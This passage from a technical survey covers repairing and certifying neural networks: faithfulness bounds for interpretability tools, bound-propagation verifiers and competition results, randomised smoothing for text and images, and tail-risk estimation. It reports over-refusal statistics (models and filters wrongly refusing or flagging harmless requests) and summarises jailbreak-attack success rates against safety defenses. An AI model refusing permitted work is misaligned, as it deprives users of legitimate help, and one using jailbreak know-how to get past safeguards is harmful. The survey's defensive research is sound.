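The overlap alone can't show whether the tool misrepresents the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the gap between them. Let $M$ be the part of the model that the tool imitates, $R$ the tool, and $\mathcal{H}$ a region of internal states that surrounds those of the reworded sentences. The gap is at most $\delta$ if

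$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \|M(h) - R(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

which means that no number in the tool's output is off by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. Bound propagation, which encloses every output a network can produce for a region of inputs, gives a certified value of $\delta$, and searching for bad cases gives a lower limit. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the certified gap at layer 1 was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the model's own internal state. Both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't just a product of loose bounds. The certificates cover one layer at a time, not the whole model.

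Training the layer-6 autoencoder to keep the gap small reduced the certified value by about 90%, but only two or three of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff think the model itself may be the reason, because GPT-2 predicts a different next token after 21% of one-word paraphrases. If the model's computation has changed, a faithful tool should show different features. A developer who suspects a feature should therefore check whether the model's answer also changed, then confirm the diagnosis by intervening in the original network.

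### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on the cause. A software fault, such as a missing control token, needs a fix in the software, because training the model to compensate would only hide the bug. Developers have four main options for repairing learned faults.

| Repair | What changes | Side effect to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions or the user's wording | Altered meaning |
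| Filter | Which inputs or outputs get through | Blocked legitimate requests |
| Fine-tuning | Many of the model's parameters | Worse performance on other tasks |
| Direct editing | Selected parameters or internal values | Changes to related facts or behaviour |

Prompt changes are easy to make and undo, but they work only if the model already has the ability it needs. When Shbita and colleagues added worked examples to prompts for drawing diagrams in code, Granite-3.3-8B's score rose from 47 to 74. On database queries in a language called GraphQL, better prompts raised the accuracy of the older Granite-3.1-8B only from about 20% to 27%. The team then trained the model on the test questions, which raised accuracy to 96%. This shows the model could produce the right queries, but it may have memorised them. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples instead brought accuracy to 50%, and mixing these with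 about a million general examples brought it to 60%. The team reports no loss on other tasks. The 60% is better evidence than the 96% that a lack of training examples had caused much of the failure.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix wrongful refusals by rewriting either just the trigger, such as changing "kill" to "terminate", or the whole prompt. On the benchmark with longer prompts, rewriting the whole prompt fixed 64% of refusals on average, while rewriting just the trigger fixed 52% but stayed closer to the original meaning. An existing fine-tuning method, tested on three open models, fixed between 7% and 61%. Zhou and colleagues also claim in the abstract that rewriting keeps models safe on harmful requests, but they report only success rate and similarity of meaning as measures of repair.

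A filter that catches harmful prompts can cause a new failure by flagging harmless ones. In a test on 300 prompts, Zhou and colleagues found that a small safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, missed 6.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 75.5% of the harmless ones. Many of the prompts were chosen to look dangerous, so the false-alarm rate on everyday requests would presumably be much lower.

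Direct editing is the most targeted option. In *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) mention ROME, a method that locates and edits individual factual associations. After an edit, a tester should check that paraphrased questions about the edited fact get the new answer and that answers about neighbouring facts have not changed. A developer can also weaken a feature while the model runs. Zhou and colleagues warn that weakening features linked to refusal makes a model answer genuinely unsafe requests too, and may harm unrelated abilities.

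### Testing the repair

Passing one rerun of the failed prompt is weak evidence that a repair worked. A prompt that used to fail 30% of the time would still pass a single run 70% of the time without any repair, and nine runs in a row 4% of the time. The new tests should include fresh paraphrases of the prompt as well as the shortened version, since a repair may work only for the wording the developer had in mind.

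Regression testing, or rerunning tests that the system used to pass, is important because successes usually far outnumber failures. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests, and a repair fixes 80% of those failures but breaks 1% of the requests that used to succeed. The failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%, but a developer who tested only the known failures would see a large improvement. Running the old and new models several times on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt reveals such losses more reliably than comparing two overall scores.

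Software faults are easier to guard against because their tests can be exact. The public code for Llama 3, for example, includes a test that checks how the tokeniser encodes special tokens. The test doesn't run the model, so it gives the same result every time.

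## Proving a property for every input in a region

A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as every image within 8/255 of a photograph. It computes bounds, layer by layer, on the values the network can produce for any input in that region, then checks whether the bounds on the final output rule out a violation of the specification.

For a classifier, the specification usually concerns the margin $m(x)$, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A sound lower bound is a number $L$ such that $L \le m(x)$ for every $x$ in the region. If the verifier finds such an $L$ above zero, the classifier gives the correct answer for every input in the region.

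### Carrying bounds through the layers

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which gives every number in the network a lowest and a highest possible value. If $a$ lies between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 3, then $a-b$ lies between −2 and 2. Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1:

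$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5), \qquad m = 2h_1 - h_2 + 0.6$$

The margin is never below 0.1, its value at $x = 0$, so the property holds. Interval arithmetic can't prove this, because its bounds of $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \le 1.5$ give only $m \ge 0 - 1.5 + 0.6 = -0.9$. No input produces this combination, since $h_1$ is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or less, and $h_2$ is 1.5 only when $x$ is 1.

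Errors like this can build up from layer to layer, but such methods still work well in practice, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Theoretical work has also looked at finding a similar network that interval arithmetic can verify, but constructing it probably takes exponential effort.

Linear bound propagation, the method behind a widely used algorithm called CROWN, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's incoming value $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, two straight lines enclose its output:

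$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The verifier starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until only the input remains. In the example, $h_2$ is at most $0.75(x+1)$, and therefore

$$m \;\ge\; 2\alpha x - 0.75(x+1) + 0.6 \;=\; (2\alpha - 0.75)\,x - 0.15$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is −0.9, the same as for intervals, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is −1.4, which is worse. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.375$, gives −0.15. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient methods to search for good slopes.

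Memory limits all of these methods. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations have to hold the network's weights and the coefficients of the lines on a single processor. They adapted techniques for training large models to spread the work over several processors.

### Splitting the region

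Even the best slope leaves the bound in the example just below zero. Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. When $x$ is 0 or less, $h_1$ is exactly 0, and the upper line for $h_2$ becomes $0.5(x+1)$, so $m \ge 0.1$. When $x$ is 0 or more, both neurons are on and $m = x + 0.1$, so $m \ge 0.1$ here too. The two cases cover the whole region, which proves the property. If either case had failed, the verifier would have split it again while searching it for a counterexample.

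A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. CROWN alone is sound but incomplete, because its bound can be below zero even when the property holds. Branch-and-bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because such a network becomes linear once every neuron is known to be on or off. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such verifier, PyRAT. But 100 undecided neurons can produce $2^{100}$ cases, so in practice a complete verifier often runs out of time.

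### Why attention is difficult

In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies each varying number by a fixed weight. In attention, it multiplies two varying numbers, because a token's score is the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k$ that both depend on the input. If one entry of each lies between 0 and 1, two planes bound their product from above:

$$qk \le q, \qquad qk \le k$$

When $q = 0.2$ and $k = 0.9$, the product is 0.18. The first plane gives 0.2, which is close, and the second gives 0.9. If the values are swapped, the second plane is closer. Taking the smaller of the two everywhere would give a tighter bound, but that bound is not linear, and the number of planes would grow exponentially through the network.

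In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) get around this by using ReLU to express the combined bound, since $\min(q,k) = q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q-k)$. They can then apply existing linear bounds for ReLU. On ten small sentiment classifiers, this gave more precise results than an earlier method in most of 1,400 tasks, but was slower. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues also propose adjustable linear bounds for these products.

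The other obstacle is the softmax, which turns the scores into weights. Suppose there are two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each between 0 and 1. The second weight is

$$a_2 = \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{s_1-s_2}}$$

Interval arithmetic on the first form puts the numerator between 1 and 2.718 and the denominator between 2 and 5.437. This bounds $a_2$ between 0.184 and 1.359, even though no weight can exceed 1. In the second form, $s_1 - s_2$ lies between −1 and 1, which gives the exact limits of 0.269 and 0.731.

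Exact limits for each weight still leave out the fact that the weights add up to 1. If the next step of the network computes $a_1 + 2a_2$, setting both weights to their lower limit of 0.269 gives 0.807. But two weights that add up to 1 can't both be 0.269. The true minimum is $0.731 + 2 \times 0.269 = 1.269$.

### An exact bound for softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve this problem exactly for any number of scores $K$. Given limits $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ on each score and fixed coefficients $c_j$ from the rest of the network, they compute

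$$\min_{\ell_j \le s_j \le u_j} \; \frac{\sum_j c_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

They prove that the minimum occurs when every score is at its upper or lower limit. They also prove that if the scores are sorted by coefficient from smallest to largest, those before some threshold take their upper limits and those after it take their lower limits.

The fraction is a weighted average of the coefficients, and raising a score gives its coefficient more weight. With the other scores fixed and $y = e^{s_j}$, the average is $(c_j y + A)/(y + D)$, where $A$ and $D$ depend on those scores. Its derivative is $(c_j D - A)/(y + D)^2$, whose sign doesn't depend on $y$, so moving the score to one of its limits never increases the average. At the minimum, coefficients below the average should have as much weight as possible and those above it as little as possible, which produces the threshold.

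The algorithm follows directly:

1. Sort the coefficients.
2. Compute running totals of $e^{u_j}$ and $c_j e^{u_j}$ from the start of the list, and of $e^{\ell_j}$ and $c_j e^{\ell_j}$ from the end.
3. Use the totals to compute the average for each of the $K+1$ possible thresholds.
4. Return the smallest.

With coefficients 1, 2 and 4 and scores between 0 and 1, the four candidates are 2.333, 1.848, 1.888 and 2.333, so the bound is the smallest, 1.848. For 49 scores, there are 50 candidates to check instead of about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of upper and lower limits.

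No sound method can compute a tighter bound from the score limits alone. It would need information that the limits omit, for example that two scores are never high for the same image. The bound is also exact only for this step. A full verifier still adds up the worst case for each row of attention weights, even if no single image produces all of those cases.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the algorithm into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

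| Task | Tokens per image | Largest pixel change | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large, but the certified rates still collapse as the region grows, and they are very low for all ten digits.

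On MNIST, the models with more tokens had higher rates, though they also cut the images into smaller patches. In a separate test on artificial data, the certified rate fell from 18.0% with four tokens to 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with sixteen, and zero with 32 or more. Between 4 and 128 tokens, the average lower bound on the margin fell by 0.33, and the average margin under the best attack fell by 0.24. About three quarters of the drop in the lower bound therefore came from inputs that an attack could bring closer to a wrong answer, and the rest came from looser bounds.

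Results are also weaker for a complete transformer block, which has more layers after the attention. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, one model classified 70.8% of images correctly. For pixel changes of up to 0.02, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images, and CROWN combined with Vertex-Softmax certified 14.0%.

However, the method took less than a tenth of a second per input on selected small models, while branch-and-bound took more than four minutes. In one comparison, the method certified 62.5% of inputs, while branch-and-bound certified 50.0% when given ten minutes per input.

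### What verifiers can solve in 2026

An annual competition gives the best overview of the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

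The next table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
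| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network in the table had no unsolved problems, while the vision transformers, one of the smallest kinds, had the most. They have only two or three layers, and each colour value may change by at most 1/255. Their score is low partly because the designers had removed most problems with easy proofs or counterexamples.

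Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty because multiplying by fixed weights is the easy part of the calculation. The number of varying inputs often matters more. Splitting each input's range in half produces 32 smaller regions for five inputs and about $10^{925}$ for 3,072 inputs. The size of the region also matters. Some of the 18 VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. Fifteen of the 18 took less than half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each.

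Even when two networks compute the same function, one can also be harder to verify than the other. The ReLUSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that its behaviour stays the same but more neurons can be either on or off within the region, which makes the property harder to prove. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One such network classified 57.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and had certificates for 35.5% of images against changes of up to 8/255.

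A different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, taking about a second for each. This result needs caution because the benchmark contains few problems with known counterexamples, so its designers warn that it may not reveal that a tool is unsound. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

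The image generators are the competition's closest match to the models people use to make pictures, but their pictures measure at most 64 by 64 pixels and they take no text prompt. Each takes a distance and four random numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. A proof therefore covers the second network's estimate, and a picture could satisfy the specification while looking wrong to a person. A diffusion model would be much harder to verify, because the bounds would have to pass through the network once for every step of noise removal.

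This benchmark also shows why sampling cannot replace a sound bound. SobolBox reports a property as proved if the most extreme outputs it can find satisfy the specification, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound. It answered all 21 problems, two of them incorrectly.

None of the benchmarks the organisers describe includes a language model that generates text. Randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers over many randomly altered copies of the input, can handle larger models but usually gives a guarantee only at a stated confidence level.

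### Regions of embeddings and sets of sentences

For text, a verifier usually works with the embeddings of words or sentences. Liu and colleagues allow the embedding of each selected word to move by up to a distance $\varepsilon$, and suggest that a proof for this region covers any synonym whose embedding lies inside it.

The region may not match the set of sentences with the same meaning. It can leave out close synonyms and include words with opposite meanings, since words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings. If the region around "good" contains "bad", a proof that the predicted sentiment is the same throughout the region also shows that the classifier gets one of the two words wrong.

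Many ordinary changes to text fall outside such a region. A misspelling such as "youneg" can turn one token into two, but moving the original embedding can't add a token. Inserted words and most paraphrases fall outside the region for the same reason.

The competition includes two sentence classifiers, one meant to recognise when someone asks whether a chatbot is human and the other to handle medical questions. Their designers altered each sentence by character, by word and by full paraphrase, converted each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. The specification requires the classifier to give every point in the box the same label as the original sentence.

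The winner found a counterexample for 61% of these boxes. Each counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, so even hundreds of rewordings would leave most of it empty. Even when a proof succeeds, somebody may word the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the much larger model that turns the sentence into numbers.

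*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* starts from a list of permitted replacements for each word. At each position, the verifier uses a box that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words, so one calculation covers every combination of replacements. The guarantee applies to real sentences, but it depends on the quality of the list and doesn't cover changes in word order.

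### Proofs based on how a network works

All these verifiers bound the network's sequence of calculations without using any knowledge of what the network has learned. In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to use an explanation of the network's mechanism in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer, trained to name the largest number in a short list.

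There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest possible proof. A shorter proof can use the explanation that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. It bounds how much the other numbers could interfere, without running the model on every list. This guarantees a minimum accuracy over all lists, which differs from a guarantee for every input near a given one.

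The team compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but for a given length, a more faithful account of the mechanism allowed a stronger one. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to assume that these errors all add up in the harmful direction, and their total can exceed the margin.

Researchers have since extended the approach, but only to other small networks for which they could still have checked every possible input. Later in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied it to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Related work that year covered networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

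## Certificates from randomised copies of the input

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many randomised copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If nearly all the copies give the same answer, a small change to the original input can't change the result. The method uses only the model's answers, so it can be used with a model of any size, whereas bound propagation requires the network's parameters and has so far worked mainly on small networks or small sets of inputs.

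### Gaussian noise

For images, software makes each copy by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. The standard procedure, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a first batch of noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run it on a larger second batch and count how often that answer appears.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit $p$ on the answer's share among all possible noisy copies, with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.
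4. If $p$ is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, report the answer and the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The majority answer stays the same for every image within the radius of the original, measured in Euclidean distance.

To see why, suppose an adversary shifts the image by a distance $r$. The noisy copies of the two images form two overlapping clouds of the same shape. The shift does most damage if the model gives the majority answer on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, since the copies on that side are the ones that become rarer. The boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the original image, and the shift brings the image $r/\sigma$ closer to it. The majority answer therefore keeps a share of at least

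$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is above one half whenever $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With a noise level of 0.5 and a lower limit of 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. After a shift of 0.5, at least 91% of the copies still give the majority answer, and after a shift of 1, at least 63% do. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, which is outside the radius. Establishing even a lower limit of 0.99 at 99.9% confidence takes 688 copies that all give the same answer.

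The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, meaning the model together with the noise and the vote. A single run of the same model on a clean image has no guarantee, although *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the radius as valid for the original model. The guarantee also holds only at the chosen confidence level, so at 99.9% the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. It also concerns the majority among all possible copies, whereas a real service takes the vote over a limited number. Near the edge of the radius, where the majority may be slim, that smaller vote can give a different answer by chance.

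### Deleting and replacing words

Nobody can add 0.3 to a word, so text methods delete words, mask them or substitute others. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, use deletion. Suppose that each copy of a text loses 90% of its words at random, and that an adversary replaces $r$ words of the original. A copy that loses all $r$ of those words looks the same whichever text it came from, and this happens with probability $0.9^r$. Even if every other copy turns against the majority answer, that answer keeps a share of at least

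$$p - (1 - 0.9^r)$$

With $p = 0.99$, this is 0.52 for six replaced words and 0.47 for seven, so the certificate covers six.

An edit-distance certificate of six guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every text that differs from the original by up to six word insertions, deletions or substitutions in total. A misspelt word counts as one edit however many tokens it becomes, because the software deletes whole words before the tokeniser runs. Since a single edit can reverse a text's meaning, the certified label may be wrong for some texts the certificate covers.

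A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel deletes more from longer texts. In a set of film reviews averaging 231 words, it deletes 90% of an average review and 95% of one twice as long, which leaves about 23 words in both cases. A variant, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of remaining words for each range of lengths. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and, in brackets, the average number of certified edits, with wrong answers counted as zero.

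| Task | No smoothing | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level ratings (Yelp) | 69.3% | 58.6% (0.75) | 57.0% (0.99) | 56.2% (0.77) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.3% (2.35) | 88.0% (2.86) | 88.1% (2.77) |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8% (5.03) | 97.7% (6.25) | 96.9% (12.35) |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% (4.94) | 97.9% (5.65) | 95.1% (10.69) |

Smoothing lowers accuracy only slightly on spam, presumably because many different words can identify an email as spam. It lowers accuracy by 11 to 13 points on the five-level ratings, where the right answer may depend on a few words. Huang and colleagues emphasise that their methods enlarge the set of certified texts by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to only about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

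Each certificate required 5,000 runs of RoBERTa, a small classifier that the team had trained on texts with deleted words. The runs took about two to four seconds in total on one graphics processor.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) substitutes words instead. A language model picks out the most important words of the input, and the software drops the rest. The software then makes copies by replacing a random selection of the remaining words with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote. With 1,000 copies per input and GPT-3.5 as the model, the average radius was 1.58 substitutions for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for GSM8K. In separate tests with Vicuna, an open model, accuracy was 91.0% on the film reviews and 84.3% on the news.

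CluCERT needs a fifth as many model calls as AdaptDel, but each call goes to a much larger model. CluCERT's certificates also don't cover insertions or deletions. The two methods' radii come from different tasks and text lengths, so they don't show which method is stronger.

A more serious problem is that CluCERT's proof doesn't fit the method. The proof assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the software replaces all the words in which they differ. But the software replaces each word with a synonym, so if an adversary changes "excellent" to "terrible", copies of one text may contain "superb" while copies of the other contain "awful". Altering the text can also change the choice of important words and the grouping. In addition, the formula assumes that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy retains an altered word, which is unsafe when an adversary picks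 the most influential words. CluCERT's radii are therefore estimates, not guarantees. On GSM8K, a valid certificate against every possible one-word substitution would be a bad sign, because the model would give the same answer no matter which number in the problem changed.

### Sorting free-form answers

Voting works for labels because many copies can receive the same label. If a model describes 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, it may write 1,000 different sentences, each with one vote. Seferis and colleagues therefore use an oracle, such as another language model, to sort the answers into classes before counting them. The oracle can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted actions, or compare it with earlier answers and start a new class if none has the same meaning. The certificate covers an answer's class but not its wording, so two answers in the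 same class may still differ in ways that matter to the user.

Comparing each answer with earlier ones also makes the trials dependent, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for independent trials. A tester can avoid this by using one batch of copies to fix the classes, then judging each answer in a fresh batch separately.

The oracle's mistakes bias the count just as a judge model's mistakes bias a measured failure rate, and the same correction applies. Let $p$ be the true share of answers in the majority class and $q$ the share that the oracle assigns to it. If the oracle makes mistakes at the same rate $\varepsilon$ in both directions, the correction becomes

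$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a lower limit of 0.90 on $q$ and an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 5%, the lower limit on $p$ is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues also prove that if the tester knows only that $\varepsilon$ is below one half, 0.90 is still a safe lower limit on $p$.

Both results fail if the mistakes favour the majority class. With an overall error rate of 5%, the true share could then be as low as 0.85. At a noise level of 0.5, this would reduce the radius from 0.80 to 0.52. An oracle that misses harmful answers makes this kind of mistake when the majority class is "harmless". The certificate still holds for the oracle's verdicts, whatever its error rate, but users care whether the answers are actually harmless.

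Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, on harmful requests that came with an image, and added noise only to the image. The average radius from 100 copies was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half the radius from 10,000. The confidence bound explains most of this difference. Even if every copy agrees, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.933 for 100 copies, 0.993 for 1,000 and 0.9993 for 10,000, which caps the radius at 0.75, 1.23 and 1.60. On four graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for ordinary use.

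### Changes to text and images together

Separate certificates for an image and a text don't protect against an adversary who changes both, because each holds only if the other input stays the same. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate. They tested it on a safety filter with memes whose picture and caption each look safe alone but are unsafe together. The adversary can alter the picture and add tokens after the caption. To make each random copy, they add Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly replace some of the added tokens.

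For the picture and the text separately, the calculation divides each copy's probability under the altered input by its probability under the original, then multiplies the two ratios. In the worst case, the filter flags exactly the copies with the lowest products, which are the ones the attack makes rarer, so a single threshold on the product determines the bound.

On about 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the joint method certified an average image radius of 3.76 while also allowing for one added token. Smoothing the image alone certified an average radius of 3.99 but gave no protection against changes to the text. The joint method's average certified limit was 3.07 added tokens, but this fell to 0.33 tokens when the adversary could replace tokens anywhere in the text.

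These radii are large mainly because the filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of all possible copies look unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. At a noise level of 1, an input for which half of the copies look unsafe gets a radius of 3.91 under this rule and zero under a majority rule. The low threshold also makes false alarms likely, since a harmless meme is flagged if even one in 10,000 of its possible copies looks unsafe. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because a filter that checks 10,000 copies will find no unsafe ones about 63% of the time if the true share is just above the threshold. Computing a joint certificate with that many copies took about 500 seconds per input.

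### Training a model on incomplete prompts

Hiding words makes a prompt harder to understand, so the model's answers to the different copies agree less often. Training on incomplete prompts can help. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests when random tokens are hidden. Their system hides some of the user's tokens in each copy, leaves the operator's instructions intact, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. A gradient-based attack succeeded 84.2% of the time against the original model and 1.2% of the time against the system when each copy kept 70% of the user's tokens.

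The certificates are much less convincing. Let $\rho$ be the share of copies in which all the changed tokens are hidden. The proof requires the winning answer's lead over the runner-up, as a share of the copies, to be greater than $2(1-\rho)$. No lead can exceed 1, so $\rho$ must be above one half. But if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, any given token is hidden in only 30% of the copies, so the proof can't certify even one changed token. The table compares the reported radii with the largest that the proof allows, and gives accuracy on MMLU.

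| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

The published theorem and algorithm use $1-2\rho$ in place of the $2(1-\rho)$ that the proof derives. The published condition is easier to meet, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. A valid certificate for six tokens would require keeping only about a tenth of the prompt, and accuracy would then be close to the 25% expected from guessing. The low attack success rate is still useful evidence about known attacks, but it doesn't prove robustness.

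### Certified changes and real ones

The next table compares some realistic changes with the certificates above.

| Change | Size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in 10% of the words of an average email in the spam test | 23 words | 12 words on average (AdaptDel+) |
| A 20-token attack added to a prompt | 20 tokens | 3 tokens on average (Delattre and colleagues) |
| A change of 8/255 to every colour value in a 336-by-336 image | 18.3 | at most 1.6 (Seferis and colleagues, 10,000 copies) |

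More noise would enlarge the image certificate only if the model could still recognise the picture. Reaching 18.3 with 10,000 copies would require noise with a standard deviation more than five times the difference between black and white. A prompt injection can add whole paragraphs of text, far more than any of these certificates cover. The certificates are most useful for long texts with simple labels when an adversary can change only a few words.

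A smoothed system may also resist changes well beyond those its certificate covers. Huang and colleagues attacked 200 film reviews without limiting the changes to the certified radius. When the attack replaced important words with similar ones, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 57.5% for AdaptDel and from 94.0% to 6.0% for an adversarially trained model. Under an attack that could also insert and delete words, the adversarially trained model was more accurate, at 73.5% compared with 66.5% for AdaptDel.

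## Bounding the probability of a bad answer to a given prompt

A model that samples its tokens can give many different answers to the same prompt. A tester who reads a few good ones doesn't know how much probability the model assigns to bad ones.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. With deterministic decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers, since more samples give it more chances to label a harmless answer as harmful.

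To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, sampled $k$ answers $y_i$ from this altered model $q$, and corrected for the change:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write as the original model counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But the result is still an estimate and can be too high or too low. A sound bound requires adding up the probabilities of actual answers.

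### Answers as a tree

All the possible answers to a prompt form a tree. It starts from an empty answer and has one branch for each possible next token, labelled with that token's probability. Each branch then splits again, until a token marks the end of the answer. The probability of an answer, or of an unfinished beginning, is the product of the probabilities along its path:

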